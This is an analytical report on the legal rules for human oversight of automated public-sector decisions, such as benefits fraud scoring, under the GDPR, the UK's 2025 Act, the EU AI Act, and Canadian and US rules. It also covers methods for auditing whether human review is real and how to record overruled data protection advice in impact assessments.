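In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22. The article would list the cases in which organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but the one for contracts would apply even where a human could have taken the decision. In October 2026 Rijo still gave the existing text as the law. Article 22 had been read as a prohibition, and Rijo described the proposal as an attempt to change that reading. The new wording would help lenders more than benefits offices,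 which would still need a law with safeguards to authorise their automated decisions.

### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law after Brexit, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

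An organisation may now take a significant decision about someone solely by automated means if it informs the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Two restrictions remain. First, if the decision uses special category data, even in part, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent to all the processing behind it. Without that consent, the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. Second, organisations cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes Parliament has approved in advance, for these decisions. This should seldom affect a benefits office, which would normally rely on its public task.

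Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected while the bill was before Parliament that this clause would remove people's existing right for every decision that doesn't use special category data. The objection is strongest for benefits, because an office that once had to find an authorising law before automating refusals can now refuse first and have a human look at the case if the claimant asks. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, warns that people who are short of money or have certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision. Benefits claimants are disproportionately likely to be in these groups. The same guidance also gives the case for allowing automation, which can be quicker and more consistent than human officers and uses criteria that an organisation can audit.

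Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal traits. A minister may make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, specifying whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. This power could make the rule clearer or weaker. For instance, regulations could declare that a certain kind of brief check counts as meaningful, and courts would then have to accept it.

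The intelligence services have a much looser test, under which a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an analyst could have intervened but never did. Police forces are subject to the ordinary test but may withhold the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

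### What the UK regulator's draft guidance adds

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). A copy of its work plan from July, *Technology*, gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still goes by "ICO", and its report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), listed the guidance as forthcoming. A few days earlier, The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) also listed the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

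The ICO will not withdraw its final version, which reflects the old law, until it has finished the draft that reflects the new law (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Meanwhile, an office would be wise to follow the draft and note which version it used.

The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is fairly strict about when a human has to act. Involvement counts only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the human can still change it. It must happen in every case, so spot checks don't suffice. Someone who only enters the data isn't meaningfully involved, and neither is someone who only designed or built the system. This last point is nearly the opposite of the position on weapons. The draft also lists what reviewers should know and be able to do, and the organisation is asked to record their involvement.

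Like Canada's directive, the draft excludes software that only applies a simple rule a human has already set, such as a terminal that rejects payment cards a shop doesn't accept. It is hard to decide whether software qualifies for this exclusion when the rule involves an evaluation.

Organisations tend to describe their systems as support for a human decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found employers describing recruitment tools this way when the tools in practice made the decisions. The report behind LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), from an innovation body for London's councils and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains why organisations do this. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law may then also require it. A council that claims its review is meaningful therefore exempts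 itself from the special rules for solely automated decisions by relying on the same review that ought to be checked.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties apply to the uses of AI that it lists as "high-risk", whether or not a human takes the final decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, who develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, who uses it. An office that builds its own software has the duties of both.

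Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Providers must build oversight measures into the system, leave measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

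The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- **Understand and monitor the system.** The officer should know that the score is unreliable for seasonal workers, and be able to notice when flags suddenly double.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act mentions this tendency particularly for systems that make recommendations to humans.
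- **Interpret the output correctly.** If a score of 90 means "in the top tenth of claims", the screen shouldn't let her read it as a 90 per cent chance of fraud.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system in a particular case.
- **Intervene or stop the system** with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act doesn't define a safe state for a benefits system. If the officer stops the software and thousands of claims stay frozen, the halt protects the office's budget but can harm the claimants. The provider and the office need to decide beforehand whether payments continue after a stop.

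All five duties concern what the overseer is *able* to do. None sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to review every output. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since an officer can know about the bias and still give in to it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the office, to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that the office controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if a court or an inquiry asks about the case two years later. It must also tell claimants that a high-risk system helps decide their case and, if it is a public authority, register its use of the system.

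The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the supervising authority and suspend use. This matters for internal dissent because an officer's written report, for example that the software wrongly flags most fruit pickers, may well give the office that reason. A manager who files the report without answering it then risks breaking the law.

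### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as face scans that unlock a work account.

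The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer errors if it depends on the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only about one false match in a hundred. But if the second checker copies the first one's answer, both will still confirm one in ten. Real checkers probably fall in between, because a close lookalike will tend to fool both.

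The two-person rule has a wide exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. The exception requires a law, so a police chief can't drop the second check just because it costs too much. The rest of Article 14 still applies. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 also forbids them from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the match.

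### The postponed dates

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. For systems already in use, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

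Until Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply, a claimant who believes an office's oversight is a sham has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. An office buying software now should still write the Article 14 duties into the contract, because a system it commissions in 2026 will probably still be running in 2028.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers even software that only assists an official. Whether the directive requires a human depends on the stakes, which departments rate by assigning each system one of four levels.

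| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Who may take the final decision | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system | At least one source of outside expertise |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | At least one source of outside expertise |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human | At least two such sources, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |

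The peer reviewers may come from other government bodies, universities, non-governmental organisations or specialist firms. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. A critical reviewer can't stop the launch, but the criticism is public while the department can still respond.

The boundary between levels II and III matters most because a human must make the final decision only at level III and above. The level depends on a questionnaire, which gives a risk score as a percentage of the maximum. Level III starts just above 50 per cent. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A system at 55 per cent then drops to level II and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. Rewarding good safeguards makes some sense, but the department answers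 the questions itself, and a generous answer can remove the requirement for a human who might have discovered that the safeguards didn't work.

### US federal waivers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the operators. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and offer people a remedy or appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to meet these requirements or stop using the systems. It doesn't govern the many benefits programmes that states run with their own software.

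An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices, including human oversight, for a particular system. To do so, the officer must determine in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, reassess it every year and publish a summary with the justification.

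Unlike a waiver under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a civilian waiver can remove the oversight itself. In return, the memorandum requires more documentation. A named office makes the decision, and outsiders can see at least a summary of the reasons. However, "unacceptable obstacle to critical operations" is a loose standard, and the officer who applies it works for the agency that wants the system.

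### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. Where AI significantly affects human rights, people must have effective procedural safeguards and a way to complain. The explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of such a safeguard. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, states can either apply its duties directly or take other suitable measures.

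A claimant couldn't win much with this wording alone, because each state decides what is adequate. The convention is more useful as a minimum standard for countries without an AI law. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU, the UK, the US and Canada have signed, but it had not entered into force by the end of 2025. The Council's list of ratifications shows its current status.

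### One benefits claim under three sets of rules

A hypothetical claim for housing support shows how far these rules differ. The office's own software scores the claim at 82 and recommends refusal for anything above 70, and an official signs the refusal. In one office, the official reads the file and changes 30 of every 200 recommendations, while in another the official signs within half a minute and changes one in 200. A low rate of changes doesn't prove that the review is poor, since a very good system would also need few, but an official who spends half a minute per file can hardly know whether the system is good.

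| Rules | Careful office | Hurried office |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably outside the prohibition | Probably solely automated; unlawful unless a law authorises it with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk; Articles 14 and 26 apply | High-risk; Articles 14 and 26 apply, and the official's lack of time may breach them |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Probably outside the special rules | Probably solely automated; lawful with the four safeguards |
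| Canada's directive | Covered; the impact level sets the duties | Covered; at levels III and IV the signature may satisfy the wording but hardly the purpose |

The AI Act doesn't cover software that only executes rules written by people, so an office whose programmers set every point in a claimant's reliability score by hand may fall outside it. Canada's directive would still apply if the benefit were federal, as employment insurance is. If the software counts as AI, its supplier might claim that it performs only a preparatory task and so isn't high-risk. That argument fails when the system profiles people, as this one does by scoring claimants' reliability.

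The timing of a review can matter more than who does it. Suppose the careful office's software stops an existing payment as soon as the score passes 70, and the official reads the file a week later. Her review is as thorough as before, but the person has already lost the money. The UK regulator's draft guidance says that an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, and stopping someone's rent money seems much the same. The office would then have two decisions to classify, an automated one to stop the payment and a human one to refuse the claim.

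If the claim is for disability support instead, the software will almost certainly use health data, and the hurried office in the UK then loses its general permission. Unless the claimant has explicitly consented to all the processing, the office needs a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision. These conditions are close to those Article 22 would impose in the EU.

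## Testing whether human control is real

Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, interviewed staff at eleven Dutch public bodies about software that picks out people or files for checking. Nearly all the bodies said that a human intervenes meaningfully before anything happens to the person, but the researchers did not check whether this happens in practice. One interviewee conceded that staff get no explanation of what the system has done, and that the process falls just short of what the data protection authority expects.

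An auditor has to check what the interviews left out, namely whether reviewers have the information, time, competence and authority to change a decision, and whether anything gives them a reason not to. The EDPS's September 2025 report lists about a dozen flawed assumptions about oversight. Several amount to assuming that a reviewer can do the job because she is present.

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on the subject in July 2025. According to its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The March consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), has the same four parts. The draft sets no pass mark because the authority thinks the right questions depend on the decision.

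### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer who sees only the data that the software used can check whether the software applied its own rules, but not whether the data were right. The Dutch draft gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud and an address field that is blank because the person's address is protected. A human may quickly spot either if the screen shows the field and she is allowed to ask about it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot bring in further facts.

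Human control also depends on how information is displayed. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger plane, which the Dutch draft attributes to bad interface design. The ship had the information, but its screens did not clearly show how the plane was moving. The crew had too little time to work this out by comparing readings by hand and doing sums in their heads or on scrap paper.

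It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the score. People tend to hold on to the first thing they are shown, so a reviewer who sees a red score or the label "potential fraudster" may make up her mind before she opens the file. Some of the bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed therefore hide the selection rules from the staff who assess the files. One of them, which uses software to offer clients extra help, does not tell its advisers a client's score or whether the client was added to the list at random.

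That seems sensible when the adviser's job is to help anyone who comes in. It works less well when the flag is an accusation, because a reviewer cannot rebut a suspicion that nobody has explained to her. This problem arose in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The EDPS suggests that auditors look at a compromise some radiology departments already use, in which the clinician records her own judgement before seeing the software's. A benefits officer could do the same, though it takes longer than agreeing with a score.

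### How much time there is

Take the invented benefits office again, with its 20 reviewers who each have 120 hours a month for flagged claims. If the cut-off produces 12,000 flags a month, their 2,400 hours allow 12 minutes per flag. Suppose a proper review takes 4 minutes to read the claim, 6 to compare it with tax and employer records, and 3 to write down the reasons. One claim in five also needs a 15-minute phone call, which adds 3 minutes to the average. The average review then takes 16 minutes, so 12,000 of them take 3,200 hours, 800 more than the office has. It can hire seven more reviewers, or raise the cut-off until the software produces only 9,000 flags a month. If it does neither, reviewers will have to skip part of the work. I expect them to skip phone calls before written reasons, because a manager checking the file would notice missing reasons but not a missing call.

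The average also doesn't show how much review times vary between cases. If one flag in ten takes an hour, those 1,200 cases take half the office's time, and the other 10,800 get 6 minutes 40 seconds each. So an auditor should ask for the spread of review times in the log as well as the mean. The log only records how long a file was open, so she should also sit beside a few reviewers and time them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends such run-throughs, with synthetic files if necessary, and says that no single number of minutes suits every decision. The EDPS checklist adds a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review.

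### Competence

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes at length. An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is working. That person cannot follow the machine's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

To judge even that, she has to know where the software tends to go wrong. An auditor could ask reviewers questions from the Dutch draft, such as which inputs matter most, how the result changes if one of them changes, how often the software is wrong, and which groups it flags more often. An officer who doesn't know which groups are flagged more often is unlikely to notice that most of the people flagged to her are fruit pickers.

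In the Basque Country, police and later judges used a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. Training and hiring can both help. One Dutch body told Drouen and colleagues that it now hires more highly educated reviewers because it wants people who will think critically about a case. If nobody can master both the subject and the software, the Dutch authority suggests a team with experts in each.

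Reviewers can also lose skills they once had. The EDPS checklist therefore includes periodic tests in which they decide cases without the software.

### Authority and incentives

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal power to change a category. But according to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped design the tool warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that advisers rarely overrode the software because they feared being punished for errors.

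An auditor who read only the rules would have concluded that the Polish advisers had authority. An auditor also has to compare what happens to reviewers when they override and when they agree. If agreeing takes a click but overriding takes a written justification and a manager's signature, the office has made agreeing easier. Where reviewers have 12 minutes for each flagged case, an override that takes ten minutes longer than an acceptance uses up most of the time meant for the next claimant.

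The EDPS wants organisations to record and analyse all overrides so that they can discover faults in the software. The Polish handbook announced much the same practice, but this frightened people. The Dutch authority accepts that monitoring can have this effect and says that much depends on how the organisation does it and explains it. One sensible precaution is to sample acceptances as well as overrides, so that staff can't avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the software.

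### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is easy to measure and report. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists it among the metrics in the final Dutch guidance. The March draft of the guidance treats it as a starting point for further investigation, and it is useful for little more than that.

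Suppose three offices each handle 12,000 flags a month, and reviewers in each override 4 per cent of them.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,200 (10%) | 480 (4%) | 480 (4%) |
| Wrong flags that reviewers catch | 480 (40%) | 480 (100%) | 144 (30%) |
| Correct flags that reviewers overturn | 0 | 0 | 336 |
| Total overrides | 480 (4%) | 480 (4%) | 480 (4%) |
| Wrong flags that reviewers miss | 720 | 0 | 336 |

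Office B has a fairly good system and excellent reviewers. Office A mistakenly lets 720 people a month go under investigation. In office C, most of the overrides are errors. The override rate alone is not enough to tell the three offices apart.

The algebra shows why. Let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct flags that they overturn. Then:

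override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The office observes only the rate at which reviewers disagree with the software, which depends on three unknowns. A rising rate might mean that the reviewers are more alert, that the software has got worse, or that the reviewers have started to distrust it without good reason.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor says that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers judged independently. It is hard to tell which without knowing how often VioGén was wrong.

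### Planting errors

The auditor can separate the unknowns by planting cases whose answers she already knows. She makes up 100 claims supposedly flagged by the software, each with an error that a careful reviewer should find, and mixes them into the normal queue. Reviewers will catch about 40 of the errors in office A, all 100 in office B, and about 30 in office C. To detect office C's habit of overturning correct flags, she also has to plant some correct ones, probably several hundred, because its reviewers overturn only about 3 in every 100.

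She can also use the catch rate to estimate how often the software's flags are wrong. If office A overrides 4 per cent of flags, catches 40 per cent of the planted errors and leaves correct flags alone, then about 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 per cent of its flags are wrong. The estimate is rough because there are only 100 planted cases. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent, which puts the share of wrong flags between 8 and 13 per cent, a range that still excludes office B's 4 per cent.

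Airport security has long used a version of this method, called Threat Image Projection. The X-ray machine occasionally shows the screener a fake image of a weapon, at unpredictable times, and then tells her whether she found it. The EDPS recommends it mainly because it keeps people alert, since attention drops when real errors are rare. The Dutch authority calls its own version "mystery shopping". Instructors could test an air-defence crew the same way by adding simulated tracks of rescue helicopters to a drill.

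Planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If the auditor plants misplaced commas but the software wrongly flags seasonal workers, the reviewers may score well and still miss most of the software's real errors. She can guard against this by thoroughly reinvestigating a random sample of real flags that reviewers confirmed. Office A confirms 11,520 flags a month, of which 720 are wrong, so a sample of 200 should turn up 12 or 13 mistakes there and none in office B. This is slow and expensive, but the auditor doesn't have to guess what kinds of errors the software makes.

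For ethical reasons, the test must use invented claimants, so that no real person's payments stop. The EDPS allows such exercises only where they harm neither the people concerned nor the reviewers' work. Reviewing the 100 wrong flags took office A about 20 hours, under 1 per cent of its capacity.

### What experiments have found

The most relevant experiment for benefits offices comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran it with 1,400 professionals who made recruitment or lending decisions. Some decided without software. Others received recommendations, either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals followed the fair recommendations no more readily than the unfair ones, which suggests that their oversight did not filter out discrimination. They also tended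 to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

The result weakens the case for relying on human reviewers to correct a biased system. But it doesn't show whether the professionals failed to notice the bias or noticed it and went along with it. Training might help in the first case, and a change of incentives in the second.

Medical experiments have had similar results. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists each assessed mammograms from a set of 50, with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

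Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reached an apparently different conclusion in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third were civil servants. Participants received a prediction along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, so the researchers found no automation bias.

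The disagreement is partly about what to compare. The radiology study compared wrong advice with right advice, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch study compared a machine's advice with a person's. The Dutch design would show no automation bias even if people followed bad advice most of the time, as long as they did so equally for both sources. Equal deference offers the benefits office little reassurance, because a mistaken colleague would not give an officer the same bad advice on thousands of files a month.

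Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the experiment with 904 participants, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not among the civil servants, whom they tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, the civil servants' result may not last and may not apply in countries without such a scandal.

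In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the military task of identifying aircraft. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers more trusting without making them more critical, but the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Its participants were also members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained operators.

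Researchers also disagree about whether explanations help reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose significantly worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggesting that good explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation simple. Both findings could be right, because an explanation that lets a reviewer check the answer quickly should help her, while one that only makes the answer sound reasonable may mislead her. An auditor can test which kind an office uses by planting the same errors with and without the explanation.

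None of these experiments reproduces an ordinary month at work, in which reviewers check thousands of mostly correct flags, have a quota to meet and report to a manager. The experiments are good evidence that reviewers often miss errors, but an office cannot rely on them to estimate how many errors its own reviewers miss.

### Ben Green's objection, and the case for better design

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight is the wrong approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it. He argues that these policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies require. In his view, the requirement therefore makes it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because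 people believe that a human will catch the mistakes. It also lets the agency and the supplier avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, since a person approved the decision.

The Dutch authority's draft cites Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, for the warning that reviewers can take the blame for harm caused by the choice to use an algorithm or by its poor design. The EDPS similarly says that a failure should lead to an investigation of alert levels, procedures and workload, as well as the reviewer. That would be fairer to reviewers, but the organisation conducting the investigation may be the one that set the workload.

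Defenders of oversight can answer that Green's evidence mostly concerns badly designed review. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training showed less automation bias. Having reviewers first judge cases independently, planting errors and setting realistic workloads might also help. This is a fair reply to the overly general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but a weaker reply to the claim that oversight makes bad systems acceptable.

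In an invented example, Office A's reviewers miss 720 of 1,200 wrong flags each month. If better design raised their catch rate from 40 to 70 per cent, which would be a remarkable improvement, they would still miss 360. If the office instead improved the software until only 4 per cent of flags were wrong, and did nothing for the reviewers, they would miss 288. The real danger is that an office that has spent its budget on reviewers may feel entitled to leave the software as it is.

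Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the reviewers. The agency could go ahead only after the public had democratically reviewed and approved that justification. Johann Laux, who defends a reformed kind of oversight, makes a rather similar proposal, which the EDPS summarises. It assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased. It would require written justifications for deploying a system, rotate the overseers, have several people decide together, let those affected go to court, and publish the results of tests of the oversight.

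The two views still differ on what should happen by default. Green would bar an agency from launching a system without evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Someone who merely favours better-designed oversight could let the agency launch and improve the review later. Green's position is stronger where a mistake costs someone their rent money, because claimants would suffer the losses while the agency improved its review. His requirement of public approval is harder to defend for minor systems, since there are many of them and few people would vote on a tool that sorts post.

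There is also a case for having no reviewer. Some of the bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed pointed out that an official who must follow a fixed decision tree adds little, and that automating such a process can be fairer and less prone to error. An office in that position should say that the decision is automated and comply with the stricter legal rules for automated decisions, instead of employing someone to approve each one as a formality.

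For everyone else, the best time to run the test is before launch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends testing the system with its reviewers, measuring how long they need and what knowledge they lack, and including the results in the data protection impact assessment. If the office also records beforehand the minimum catch rate it will accept, a data protection officer who doubts the reviewers can object to a specific figure.

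## Recording and overruling advice in an impact assessment

A data protection officer who doubts that reviewers will catch enough errors can say so in the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before any high-risk use of personal data. She can't veto the system, and the head of the organisation may reject her advice, so an auditor needs to be able to find out later who rejected it and why.

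### When an office needs an assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) whenever a planned use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article names three such cases. One is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that an organisation uses as a basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The others are large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

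The benefits office's program falls under the first case, which doesn't contain the word "solely". So an office that puts an officer between the score and the decision may fall outside Article 22, but it still needs a DPIA. The EDPB's draft *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) also lists signs of high risk that come from guidance, including scoring people, matching datasets and using data about vulnerable people, all of which the program does.

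When an office decides that it doesn't need an assessment, the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* recommends recording that decision and the data protection officer's advice on it. The office then has no assessment form on which the officer can record later objections.

### What the law requires and what guidance adds

The ICO divides a DPIA into seven steps, from identifying the need for one to signing it off, and wants it to run alongside project planning. Only some of these steps come directly from the GDPR. The ICO's guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

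| Matter | The GDPR requires the organisation to | The ICO's guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | Seek her advice | Record the advice, and the reasons for not following it |
| People affected | Seek their views "where appropriate" | Consult them unless there is a good reason not to, and give reasons for departing from their views |
| Sign-off | Take responsibility, with no particular signatory | Record the measures, the remaining risk and who approved them |
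| High risk remains | Consult the regulator before starting | Do so even if the benefits seem to justify the risk |
| Publication | Nothing | Publish the DPIA or a summary, as good practice |

The duty to record reasons for overruling the data protection officer is weaker than the ICO's sample template suggests. The template uses the word "must", but organisations don't have to use it. The ICO's guidance says in one place that they "should" record their reasons and in another that they "need to". The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply, which is hard without reasons on file. An auditor can criticise a missing reason on that ground, but shouldn't report it as a failure to seek advice.

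The law protects the officer herself more firmly. Her employer may not instruct her on how to do her job or punish her for doing it, and she reports directly to top management. The ICO adds that an organisation must not give her duties in the assessment that conflict with her independence, such as approving the remaining risks, because she would later have to monitor her own decision. At the ICO, the owner of the information signs before launch and can raise doubts with the data protection officer or a risk board.

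If a high risk remains after all the planned measures, the office must send the DPIA to the regulator and wait. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and may take six more in complex cases. *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, lists possible outcomes including a warning, a limit on the processing and a ban, which is the closest thing to a veto in this procedure.

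The office itself rates the remaining risk. If the data protection officer thinks the risk is high and the head of the office writes "medium", the office doesn't consult the regulator. The officer's recorded disagreement may be the only sign that it should have.

### The sign-off table

ICO's *Sample DPIA template*, which dates from 2018, ends with a table that asks for a name, position and date on its approval lines. Its contents are roughly these:

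| Item | Note in the template |
|---|---|
| Measures approved by | Add the actions to the project plan, with dates and people responsible |
| Residual risks approved by | Consult the ICO before accepting any high risk |
| DPO advice provided | The officer advises on compliance, the measures and whether to proceed |
| What the officer advised, in brief | |
| Advice "accepted or overruled by" | Anyone who overrules the officer must give reasons |
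| Consultation responses reviewed by | Explain any decision that departs from individuals' views |
| DPIA kept under review by | The officer should also review compliance |

Someone has to put their name to the "accepted or overruled" line, which makes the decision hard to hide. The ICO's own example in *Step 7* is less helpful, because the same table lists "A Person" as the source of the advice but leaves both the summary and the "accepted or overruled" line blank. An office that copied this would record that someone gave advice, but not what the advice was or whether it was accepted.

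The EU's draft template has no field for recording that the office overruled the data protection officer's advice. It asks for the officer's opinion and then for an explanation of how the office has implemented it, which assumes that the office always does. The office then ticks one of four outcomes: rejected, sent to the regulator, approved, or approved on listed conditions. It doesn't have to justify its choice. Conditional approval is useful because the office can accept the officer's advice by making it a condition of launch.

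CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, asked the EDPB to add a field to its template for recording any decision not to follow the officer's advice, and the reasons for it. It also wanted the template to show that the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, makes the decision and the officer only advises. Comments closed on 9 June 2026. The EDPB intends national authorities to adopt the final template or make their own compatible with it, so a field missing from it could be missing across the EU. The EDPB's explainer describes the template as a minimum record, so offices can add the field themselves.

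### An adequate reason and an empty one

Suppose the benefits office tries out its fraud model. Of the flags on seasonal workers, 15 per cent are wrong, compared with 8 per cent for everyone else. The data protection officer advises against launching until the office drops one variable, the number of employers in the past year, and gives its reviewers more time. A panel of claimants wants the office to scrap the model and check claims at random. Here are the main lines of the table, filled in twice:

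| Item | Adequate version | Empty version |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of DPO advice | Do not launch yet. Drop the employers variable, which wrongly flags seasonal workers. Reviewers have 12 minutes for a 16-minute review. | The DPO raised concerns about fairness and resources. |
| Accepted or overruled by | Head of the office, 4 May. Accepted on time, overruled on the variable. | Project board |
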